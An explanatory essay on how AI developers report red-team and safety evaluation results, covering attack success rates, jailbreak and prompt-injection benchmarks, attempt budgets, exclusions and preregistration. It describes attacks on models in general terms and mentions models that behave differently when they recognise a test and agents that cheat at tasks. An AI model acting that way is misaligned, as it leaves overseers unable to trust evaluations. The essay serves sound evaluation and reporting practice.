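# Reporting AI Red-Team and Deployment Safety Results Without Selective Omission

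## What a safety rate counts and how cases go missing

AI developers test their models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release. They publish part of what they find in a system card, the document that sets out a model's evaluations and safeguards. Much of the evidence in a system card is given as percentages, such as how often the model gave harmful help or how often an attacker got past its safeguards. These percentages can mislead even when every number behind them is correct, because they depend on which cases the developer counted and which went missing. This matters because readers tend to take a low percentage as a sign that the model is safe.

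OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a typical recent card, has separate entries for jailbreaks (inputs written to get a model past its safeguards), jailbreaks spread over several turns, prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page), and cases that users flagged.

### Red teaming, judges and the attack success rate

Red teaming is deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. A red-teamer might give the model misleading instructions, ask it to play a role, or keep rephrasing the same question.

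Some red teaming only looks for examples of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "existence proof". One success shows that the failure can happen, so the tester is free to follow hunches, change tactics and stop as soon as something works. To measure how often attacks succeed, the tester has to decide beforehand what to try, and then count every try, including the ones where the model behaved well.

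A per-message success rate is misleading when a red-teamer adapts each message to find a failure. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, and only the hundredth works. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, would count the whole campaign as a single trial because the messages depend on one another, so the attack succeeded in one trial out of one. Counting each message as a trial would instead give a success rate of 1%. A less skilled expert who needed two hundred messages would halve that rate and make the model look twice as safe.

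A judge also has to decide whether an attack worked. The judge can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain phrases, or a second AI model that grades the reply. Judges make mistakes, which can change a comparison. When OpenAI ran jailbreaking tests on Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, the Claude models generally did less well than OpenAI's o3, but in one scenario they did as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

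The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, in which the judge found the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it is usually calculated as a share of goals, although the name suggests a share of attacks. Counting goals gives very different results from counting attempts, because a tester may pursue a single goal, such as getting help with a phishing website, once or several hundred times before marking it as met.

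Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. They drew 392 responses per goal for their own method and passed the most promising one to the judge, but drew only one response for the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two percentages which method is better.

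Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and gave each one to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. Even without a jailbreak, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% with one reply per request, but the two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only rough.

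### The parts of a rate

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking two questions about AI safety tests that a scientific journal club asks about any paper: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? For a rate, answering the first question means identifying five things. The event is whatever counts as a failure. The numerator is the number of events, and the denominator is the number of cases in which one could have occurred. The unit is what makes up one case, such as a prompt, a response, a conversation, an agent's run at a task or a whole campaign. The test population is the set of requests or situations from which the cases come.

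An invented example shows how much each part matters. A developer sends a chatbot 100 harmful requests, five times each, and collects 500 responses. The judge marks 30 responses as harmful, and those 30 came from 20 of the requests.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses among all responses | 30 / 500 | 6.0% |
| A different event: 25 responses that gave partial help count as well | 55 / 500 | 11.0% |
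| A different unit: requests with at least one harmful response | 20 / 100 | 20.0% |
| A mismatched denominator: requests on top, responses below | 20 / 500 | 4.0% |
| A smaller numerator: 10 harmful responses were too long for the judge and drop out | 20 / 490 | 4.1% |
| A different population: 100 old requests join the test, and the model refuses them every time | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. Its rate runs from 3% to 20%, and only the 4.0% involves an outright error.

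Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, for a total of 1,640, and Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur concludes that nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience because users receive responses. It is easy to divide 4 by 1,640 by mistake and get 0.24%, but that figure is misleadingly low and is not a valid rate, because it divides a number of prompts by a number of responses.

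Longer units give a model more chances to fail. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic fails a model on a simulated conversation if any response in it is inappropriate. Under that rule, a 3% failure rate per conversation could be a better result than a 1% failure rate per response. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an outside record of safety tests on 78 models, lists the event and unit next to each benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 5.7% for chemical misuse, which is the chance of a break within one attempt, and 8.0% for reward hacking, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated at its task. The labels let a reader see that the higher figure does not make cheating the more serious problem.

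The test population is usually the hardest part to judge. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

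Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and not necessarily better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that were prone to second-guessing the purpose of a test and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some help in ranking them. But it was a poor guide to how often any one model would ignore a warning in real use.

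### Four places where cases go missing

Attempts can go missing within a test when a run crashes or hits a time limit, an engineer stops a run that looks risky, or the judge cannot interpret a reply. The analyst then computes the rate from the remaining attempts. In the table above, losing ten of 500 responses lowered the rate by almost a third.

Developers can also pool unlike tests into one average, which then depends on how many easy and hard attacks it includes. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), research by a security vendor, reports a model with a headline attack success rate of 2.19% but a multi-turn attack success rate of 11.16%. Cisco's data may include every case, but a reader who sees only the headline rate won't know that multi-turn attacks succeed about five times as often.

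After release, developers count incidents in real use, and the uneventful cases go missing. Whether forty incidents in a month is a good record depends on exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred and been noticed. If incidents fall from forty to twenty while monitored use falls by three quarters, the incident rate has doubled.

Finally, whole evaluations can go unpublished, and a reader is unlikely to notice because nothing in the published record shows that they are missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises public AI test results into a common format, covers only the results that reach its database. Its developers think the missing results probably differ systematically from the collected ones, but they have no model of how.

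### Concealment and ordinary exclusion

A developer could do any of this on purpose to hide a result it knows is bad. But many exclusions have innocent explanations, and some are clearly right. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that their judge was flagging replies as harmful when they contained only a technical marker. Filtering out those replies lowered the success rate and made it more accurate.

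Other exclusions are reasonable individually but still bias the safety rate in the developer's favour. A developer might cap agent runs at thirty minutes to save money and score only the runs that finish. If agents misbehave more in long runs, the cap excludes a larger share of failures than of passes. Staff may also search every surprising failure for a technical fault that would justify excluding it, but accept passes without checking them.

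Selection can happen without excluding any attempts. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 as describing a process in which the company runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, uses the results to steer the training, and releases a snapshot once it passes enough tests. The released model would then pass enough tests because that was the condition for releasing it. The card does not state this condition; nostalgebraist inferred it. But even if the company merely favored snapshots with better results, the tests would make the released model look safer than it is, since some snapshots pass partly by luck.

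Omissions do far less harm when the developer declares them, because readers can allow for them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic logged a correction to a web-research score after a check flagged 11 answers the model had reached by unintended routes. Eight of the 11 held up when Anthropic reran the problems, and the score moved from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also noted in the log that it had re-checked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic skipped some manual tests, giving as its reason that it already had a more capable model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, disliked the habit but accepted the reasoning. Redactions can be declared too. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw the evidence behind a 2025 Anthropic risk report and found that the redactions in the public version were accurately marked and, on balance,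 justified.

Excluding cases without disclosing it distorts a safety rate as much when done in good faith as when done to hide failures. Outsiders usually cannot tell which happened, so reporting rules have to work without anyone guessing at motives.

### Complete-case reporting and complete-case analysis

Complete-case reporting, the remedy for missing attempts, means publishing the outcome of every planned attempt or the reason it has none. The name is unfortunate because statisticians have long used "complete-case analysis" for nearly the opposite practice of computing a result only from the cases with a recorded outcome. "Complete" describes the list of cases in the reporting term and each case's record in the statistical one.

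In a hypothetical test of 100 planned attempts, the judge scores 80 and finds 8 successful attacks. Another 12 attempts time out, staff stop 5, and the judge cannot score the remaining 3. A complete-case analysis gives 8 out of 80, or 10%, and leaves out the other 20. A report that accounts for all 100 attempts includes all of these counts. It shows that 20 attempts have no outcome, more than twice the number of successes. The 10% is a fair estimate if the missing outcomes are unrelated to whether an attack would have worked, but readers can consider that question only if they know outcomes are missing.

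A developer can do both by publishing the full account and then the 10% with a label. From here on, "complete-case reporting" means the full account, and "complete-case analysis" means the calculation that leaves cases out.

### Who relies on these figures

Developers are the first to rely on safety rates. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. If the rate leaves out long runs, a release team may choose safeguards that suit short ones and train against the wrong problem. Outsiders would struggle to catch the mistake, because developers often don't explain how they get from a result to a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that readers cannot tell what score would have put Anthropic's newest model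 over its next biological-risk threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the complaint to OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

According to Kaur, regulators have begun to rely mainly on these evaluations as empirical evidence for oversight. A regulator who sees incident counts without knowing how much each system is used could relax supervision of a system that is getting worse, or be strictest with the developer that has the most users.

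Buyers are more likely to see a blended score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, partly to help decision-makers choose a model. An index is a reasonable place to start, but a model can rank well on one while doing badly in multi-turn evaluations. A company that wants a model for long customer conversations therefore needs the multi-turn result.

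Researchers compare published rates to learn which attacks and defences work, but they may credit a method with an advantage that came from giving it 392 tries and the other method one. They can seldom correct the comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. They ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. In a preliminary review of nine documents from developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm measure with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

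## Deciding what will be counted before testing

A developer should define numerators and denominators in a plan before anyone has seen a result, because they are hard to supply later if nobody recorded them. Once the results are in, the team knows whether each counting choice will raise or lower the rate, and even an honest team finds it easier to accept the choices that make its results look better.

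The plan below is hypothetical. The developer of an email assistant has built a filter against prompt injection and wants to know whether it works.

| Entry | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter makes it harder for a poisoned email to get private messages out of a user's mailbox |
| Estimand | The share of attack goals reached within ten attempts, without the filter minus with it |
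| Success criterion | A private message goes to an address the user did not name |
| Population of goals | 200 goals drawn at random from 1,000 that the security team wrote from past reports |
| Attacker's conditions | Sees the assistant's replies but not the filter's, and may rewrite the email after each failure |
| Attempt budget | Ten emails per goal, stopping at the first success |
| Unit | One goal |
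| Exclusion rule | Leave out an attempt only if the server log shows an outage; whoever decides sees that log but not what the assistant did |
| Analysis | Same 200 goals with and without the filter; report success after one attempt and after ten, with margins of error |

The claim comes first because the other entries depend on it. For example, an attacker who sends the same email to a million users gets one attempt at each, so the success rate after one attempt matters most. An attacker who wants one executive's mailbox can keep trying for weeks, so the success rate after one attempt is a poor measure of that risk.

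The unit is a goal because ten emails written for the same goal depend on one another. The margin of error should therefore be based on 200 goals, not 2,000 emails. The developer should also log which email succeeded so that it can calculate the success rate after any number of attempts up to ten.

### The estimand

The estimand is the quantity that a reported rate estimates. It is the rate the developer would find with a perfect judge and unlimited goals from the same population.

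Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain the idea with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, whose survival the percentages only estimate. If the researchers had measured survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for the standard one, adding more patients would not make the comparison valid.

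For red teaming, they define the estimand through a probabilistic threat model. In security work, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Theirs has three parts:

- The success criterion, s, takes a response and the request behind it, and returns 1 if the response is unwanted behaviour and 0 if it is not.
- The goal distribution, D, covers the requests an attacker might make and how likely each one is.
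- The conditions, C, are the attacker's method, resources, information and constraints.

The developer also has to choose how to combine several outcomes for the same goal. If L(r) is the system's response to a request r drawn from D, then with one response per request the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(L(r), r) = 1 ]

or the chance that a random request draws unwanted behaviour on one try. If a goal counts as reached when any of K responses is unwanted, the estimand becomes

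α(K) = Pr[ at least one of s(L₁(r), r), …, s(L_K(r), r) equals 1 ]

Researchers publish estimates of both as the "attack success rate".

Nobody can look up s directly, so the developer approximates it with a judge and uses a finite list of requests to stand in for D. The plan should therefore state the success criterion separately from the judge's instructions, so that the judge can be checked against it. The criterion also has to be a sensible definition of unsafe behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that defining unsafe behaviour as "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be perfectly precise but useless.

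They then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the rates measure them. A margin of error doesn't show whether either condition holds, because it only accounts for random sampling variation.

### Conceptual coherence

The comparison by Huang and colleagues fails on coherence because their own method, Generation Exploitation, had 392 chances per goal (eight responses from each of 49 configurations of the model), while the older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, had only one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient builds its attack over 500 steps, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of its intermediate attacks and count a goal as reached if any of them worked.

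They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the original 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 configurations, or 240,100 responses per model. When they counted one response per request, about 20% of requests succeeded at almost every configuration. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses was harmful, the success rate rose as the settings became more random.

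More random sampling can raise the best-of-49 success rate without changing the average. In an invented example with ten requests, two always succeed at a cautious setting and eight never do, so the rate is 20% whether the tester draws one response or 49. At a more random setting, each request succeeds one time in five. The rate for a single response is still 20%, but with 49 responses every request is almost certain to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly higher, which is enough to produce a success when the tester has 49 tries.

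In their other experiment, plain requests repeated 50 times reached a success rate of 0.83, which gives a baseline for evaluating jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues, who wrote those requests, had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per goal. The best scored 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Even allowing for the different judges, an elaborate attack shows little if it doesn't clearly outperform repeating the plain request. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are no guide to current models, but the counting error would be the same on any model.

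Coherence can fail even when every goal gets the same number of tries. Researchers often compare success rates across kinds of harm and conclude that a model is weaker on, for example, adult content than on crime. Unless they matched the requests for difficulty, the requests for one kind of harm may have been much harder than those for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if both sets of requests reflect what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often each harm occurs in use.

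### Measurement validity

A test can have a sensible estimand and still measure something else. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, a category OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, that seven were debatable, and that answering the other two would not violate it. One of those two asked whether the model could write policy proposals for a candidate. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. This check doesn't require test results, so a developer can do it before testing and replace the requests that fail.

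The judge is the other weak point, especially if it makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

Two results from the same test may not be comparable. If the questions end up in a new model's training data, the test no longer measures the same thing. Sometimes the tests have to differ. For example, a developer checking for toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French prompts but a single definition of toxicity.

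### Success after k attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes Anthropic's launch chart, in which the model gives way to 4.7% of prompt injections at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Anthropic's system card uses these attempt limits for Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also traces the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrongly presented them as coding results. The card's coding test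 allowed 1 and 200 attempts. Attack success rates there were 0.3% and 10.0% with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, and 0.7% and 17.5% without it.

The formula does not reproduce the tool-use figures:

| Attempts | Reported | Equal, independent attempts at 4.7% | 63% of targets give way to 7.5% of attempts, 37% never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
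| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

If every target were equally vulnerable, a hundred attempts on each would break almost all of them. The last column, an invented mixture of soft and hard targets, comes much closer. Its average success rate at one attempt is also 4.7%, but many later attempts are made on targets that never break. Whenever targets differ in vulnerability, a formula that uses their average will overstate the success rate after several attempts.

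That doesn't establish that 37% of the targets were immune. Other mixtures would fit the three points about as well, including one in which attacks on the hard targets succeed once in several thousand attempts. The attempts may also be related. If an attacker sends ten variants of one trick and nine fail, the tenth will probably fail too, which flattens the curve in the same way. Results for each target would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are not a sound basis for estimating the rate at 1,000.

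Adaptive attackers change the formula itself, because the chance of success is no longer the same at each attempt. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ the chance that the second works after the first has failed, and so on, then the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

An attacker's chance of success on later attempts rises if it learns from failures and falls if it runs out of ideas. Across many goals, the average chance also falls because the easy goals are achieved first, leaving the harder ones. The coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. If every attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed against about 45% of goals, but Anthropic reported 10.0%. The differences between goals probably outweighed whatever Shade learned.

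The choice of attempt budget can decide whether a safeguard seems to work. In the Opus 4.5 card's computer-use test, extra safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% at one attempt. At 200 attempts, the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The 200-attempt percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the rise came from a single goal out of 14, so it is no evidence that the safeguards did harm. But a developer who chose the budget after seeing these results could report either a clear improvement or none.

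### Attempt budgets in system cards

Developers differ in whether they state how many attempts an attacker was allowed. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 had results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for tool use, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score on known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had published one, without results for repeated attempts.

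By July, Anthropic was using a different attempt budget. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15 for Claude Opus 5, against 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, was at 16.5% after 15 attempts. These results can be compared with one another because they come from the same test. However, the drop from the 33.6% that Opus 4.5 scored at ten attempts to 2.0% does not show that Anthropic cut the risk by a factor of 17, because both the benchmark and the attempt budget had changed.

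The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0.0% success rate after 200 attempts. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a 78.6% success rate against the same model, also after 200 attempts. Zeros in later system cards need the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts the attacker had in each scenario and how good those attempts were.

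Summaries tend to omit details such as the attacker and its budget. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the new model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. That comparison is useful only if both models faced the same attacker with the same budget, which readers have to confirm for each test.

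### Rules for leaving attempts out

An exclusion rule changes the quantity being estimated, so it belongs in the plan. In its browser test, Anthropic plants malicious instructions in web pages and counts only those the model views. Anthropic gives the sensible reason that models take different routes through a website and encounter different numbers of attacks.

Suppose a tester plants 100 attacks, the model views 60, and six succeed. The success rate is 10% of the attacks viewed and 6% of those planted. The 10% rate better measures how well the model resists attacks it views, while the 6% rate is closer to the risk for a user, who also benefits when the model never opens a page containing an attack. Either rate can be right for a given claim, but a developer who chooses after seeing both is likely to find reasons to report the 6% because it makes the model look safer.

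A good exclusion rule refers only to things that have no bearing on whether the attack worked, such as a server outage. "Leave out unrealistic attempts" is a bad rule because people are quicker to call an attempt unrealistic when it succeeded. If a rule needs judgement, the person applying it should not know the outcome. The plan should also state what happens to runs that crash or time out, since they still count as planned attempts.

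### Preregistration

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan, before the researchers have any results, where they cannot quietly change it. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials. Readers can then check whether the published paper reports the outcome the researchers planned to measure or one they picked later because it looked better.

The formula for repeated attacks also applies when an analyst without a plan can try several comparisons. Suppose a filter has no effect, and the developer can choose between two attempt budgets, three judge thresholds and two exclusion rules, which makes 12 possible comparisons. If each independently has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The real figure would be lower because the comparisons share the same data, but still well above 5%. With a preregistered plan,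 the developer has one main comparison, and readers can treat the other 11 as secondary.

A developer that does not want to publish its list of attacks in advance can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file. When the developer later releases the plan or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the file can recalculate the code, which will not match if the text has been changed.

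Preregistration has limits. A developer could run the test privately, see the results and then register a plan to match. It could also register a poorly designed test and follow it faithfully.

### Exploratory red teaming

Red-teamers can fairly object that their work doesn't follow a script, and that a list of messages fixed months earlier would test only attacks the developer already knew. Anthropic similarly warns in both of its cards that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

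A test plan doesn't have to specify the attack messages in advance. Shade changes its attacks as it goes, but Anthropic could still report a set budget of 200 attempts and a rule that a goal counts as reached if any attempt succeeds. Human red-teamers can work the same way, choosing their own tactics within a plan that sets their goals, a time limit and a definition of success.

The objection does hold for failures nobody thought to list as goals. Finding those takes open-ended exploration, which Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their argument. They cite a 2024 post in which Anthropic described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

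Developers should do both exploratory and confirmatory testing and report the results separately. Exploratory results are examples, so a developer can publish what happened and how much effort it took, but not a success rate. If exploration turns up something worth measuring, the developer writes a plan and then runs a confirmatory test on goals that were not used in the exploration.

Fresh goals are necessary because choosing the best result from many also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a safety instruction on the same 50 attacks, and each lets through 20% of attacks on average. If the results vary independently, the best-scoring wording will typically let through only about 10%. On 50 new attacks it would probably let through around 20%, and that is the figure to publish. The same bias arises when attackers score a method on the goals they used to tune it. Chouldechova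 and colleagues treat success on those goals and success on new ones as different estimands.

Plans sometimes have to change, for example because a judge turns out to be broken or a test becomes so easy that every model passes. The developer should record the date of each change, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. If they had, the report should give the rate under both the old and new rules.

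Anthropic did much of this when it replaced the computer-use attacker. It explained that Opus 4.5 had reached 0% on the old version, and it also ran Opus 4.6 against the old attacker so readers could compare the two models. Without extended thinking or safeguards, the attack success rate at 200 attempts fell from 28.6% for Opus 4.5 to 7.14% for Opus 4.6. In the same card, Anthropic disclosed that it had corrected the grading of the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and dropped direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. After these changes, Opus 4.5 scored 16.5% at 100 attempts, compared with 63.0% in the launch chart. Without the disclosure, a reader who had seen only the launch chart might have thought the model had become safer.

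Anthropic was less clear about its browser test. The attacker had 100 attempts per scenario in the Opus 4.5 card but ten in the Opus 4.6 card, and a program replaced the AI model that had judged success. Anthropic said it had added newer and more varied scenarios, but its description of the test did not point out the other two changes. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded against the model with its improved safeguards. The later card gives 0.21% for what appear to be the same safeguards, and readers cannot tell from the two percentages how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, the fewer attempts or the new judge.

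## Accounting for every planned attempt

Some planned attempts never receive a score. A disposition table records what happened to every planned attempt, so readers can see how the planned total was reduced to the denominator of the published rate.

### The disposition table

CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised clinical trials, recommends a participant flow diagram. The diagram shows the number of people in each treatment group, the number who received the treatment, the number who dropped out and why, and the number in the final analysis. Readers can use it to check that every participant is accounted for.

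A table can do the same job for the hypothetical email filter. The developer planned to try 200 attack goals on the assistant without the filter and the same 200 with it. Suppose the test went like this:

| What became of the goal | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 200 |
| Never run, because the money ran out | 0 | 4 |
| Staff stopped the run | 0 | 2 |
| Technical failure | 3 | 5 |
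| Timed out before the tenth email | 2 | 14 |
| Judge could not score the reply | 1 | 3 |
| Scored | 194 | 172 |
| Scored: attack succeeded | 58 | 26 |
| Scored: attack failed, assistant did the user's task | 127 | 118 |
| Scored: attack failed, assistant refused the user's task | 9 | 28 |

Coverage, the number of scored attempts divided by the number planned, is 97% without the filter and 86% with it. Among the scored goals, attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time without the filter and 15.1% with it. Runs with the filter also timed out seven times as often, perhaps because the filter slows the assistant down, and the assistant refused the user's own task about three times as often. Reporting only the two success rates would omit both of these differences.

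To build the table, the developer numbers every planned goal before testing starts, then assigns each goal exactly one final disposition. Counting only the logs of finished runs would miss runs that never started, because they leave no log. Whoever assigns the dispositions should not know whether the attack was working, as with the plan's exclusion rule.

An interrupted goal may still provide some data. The plan stops at the first success, so if the server crashes after the sixth email, none of the six emails succeeded. The developer doesn't know whether an attempt would have succeeded by the tenth, but can still include the goal in the success rate after one attempt.

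### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Patients in clinical trials also drop out of treatment, and statisticians have two main ways of handling this. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, including people who stopped taking the drug. Per-protocol analysis compares only the people who followed the protocol.

The argument for intention-to-treat analysis is that random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and leaving people out afterwards can undo that. For example, if a drug does nothing except upset the stomach, the 20 sickest of its 100 patients might stop taking it. The remaining 80 would be healthier on average than the 100 people in the comparison group, so a per-protocol analysis would make the drug look effective.

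The filter test has the same weakness. If the filter caused most of the 14 timeouts, and these occurred mainly on elaborate attacks, then dropping them means the filtered assistant is scored on easier goals than the unfiltered one. Keeping all 200 goals for both assistants avoids this. It also fits a claim about real use, since users experience the filter's delays and refusals too.

A patient who quits a drug can still come back for a check-up three years later, so an intention-to-treat analysis usually has a real outcome to count. But a crashed run has no outcome, so a developer who keeps it in the denominator must decide how to count it, and random assignment doesn't help with that decision.

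Unlike doctors, AI testers can give both systems the same goal and run it again. A developer can then compare the systems only on goals that both completed, which is fair for those goals but ignores the rest. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) handled missing scores in two ways in *From Evidence to Action*, a study of whether agents gather the evidence they need before acting, for example before issuing a refund. In one control experiment, they kept a task only if all three of its variants had a score under both conditions. When they compared harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, they included every planned run and counted unscored runs as unsuccessful, which is close to intention-to-treat.

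Per-protocol analysis is sometimes the better choice for an AI test. Anthropic's browser test takes a similar approach by counting only the attacks a model viewed.

### Technical failures and timeouts

A technical failure is a fault outside the system under test, such as a lost server or a broken test environment. The developer can leave the attempt unscored, rerun it or count it as a failure. The first two are reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the system, but this is not always easy to tell.

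When a program runs out of memory, for example, either the agent or the test may be at fault. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, test how well AI agents speed up scientific programs. They replace runs lost to cloud failures but count running out of memory as the agent's failure. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found some with resource limits so tight that even the known correct solution could hit them. In those tasks, the test is at fault. Their repair gives the correct solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. A developer could apply the same standard and blame the agent for exceeding a limit only if a correct run fits comfortably within it.

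Researchers must also look for faults in good results as well as bad ones. Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) checked 405 runs by hand in *Async-RBench*, a test of agents that delegate work to other agents. The human reviewers agreed with the automatic scorer on 96.6% of the items, and every disagreement came from an infrastructure failure. Zeng and colleagues then screened all their runs for the same faults and reran the affected ones.

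A timeout is different because a time limit is part of the test. If the plan sets a thirty-minute limit, an agent that hasn't finished by then still has a result, and the judge should grade whatever it has done. Of the timed-out Terminal-Bench runs that Buchanan and colleagues graded, 11.8% passed. In an attack test, if an assistant sends out a private message in the fifth minute and then runs until the limit, the attack has still succeeded. The email plan set a limit of ten emails but no time limit, so a goal that the test software cut off after four emails has no outcome under that plan.

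Even a correctly graded timeout needs its own row, because a model that is too slow to finish a task may still be able to do it. The difference matters greatly for a safety claim, since a patient attacker can wait. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed runs had timed out, with the share ranging from 18% under one harness to 68% under another. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness than in another at the standard time limit, but most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. In a 2026 audit of 102 evaluations, 79 did not separate an exhausted budget from a failure.

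### Refusals and replies nobody can score

A refusal usually counts as an outcome. In a test of harmful requests, it means the attack failed. But the developer has to check which component refused. If the AI model that writes the attacks refuses to write one, the target was never attacked, so the attempt counts as missing. If a separate safety filter stops the run, the result applies to the model and filter together.

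Liu and colleagues faced the last case when Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of 32 optimisation tasks because they flagged the sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. Anthropic's coding tool normally passes flagged requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' set-up sent everything back to Opus 5.5, so the runs ended. Opus 5.5 cut the programs' running time by an average of 59.4% with the three tasks scored as zero, and by 65.6% with them excluded. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for those tasks, as a stand-in for the missing fallback, gives 65.2%.

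Liu and colleagues put the 59.4% in their main table and explain the other two. The choice does not affect the order of the top models here. Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol is third with 49.2%. To overtake Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 would have needed to cut the programs' running time by about 85% on the three missing tasks.

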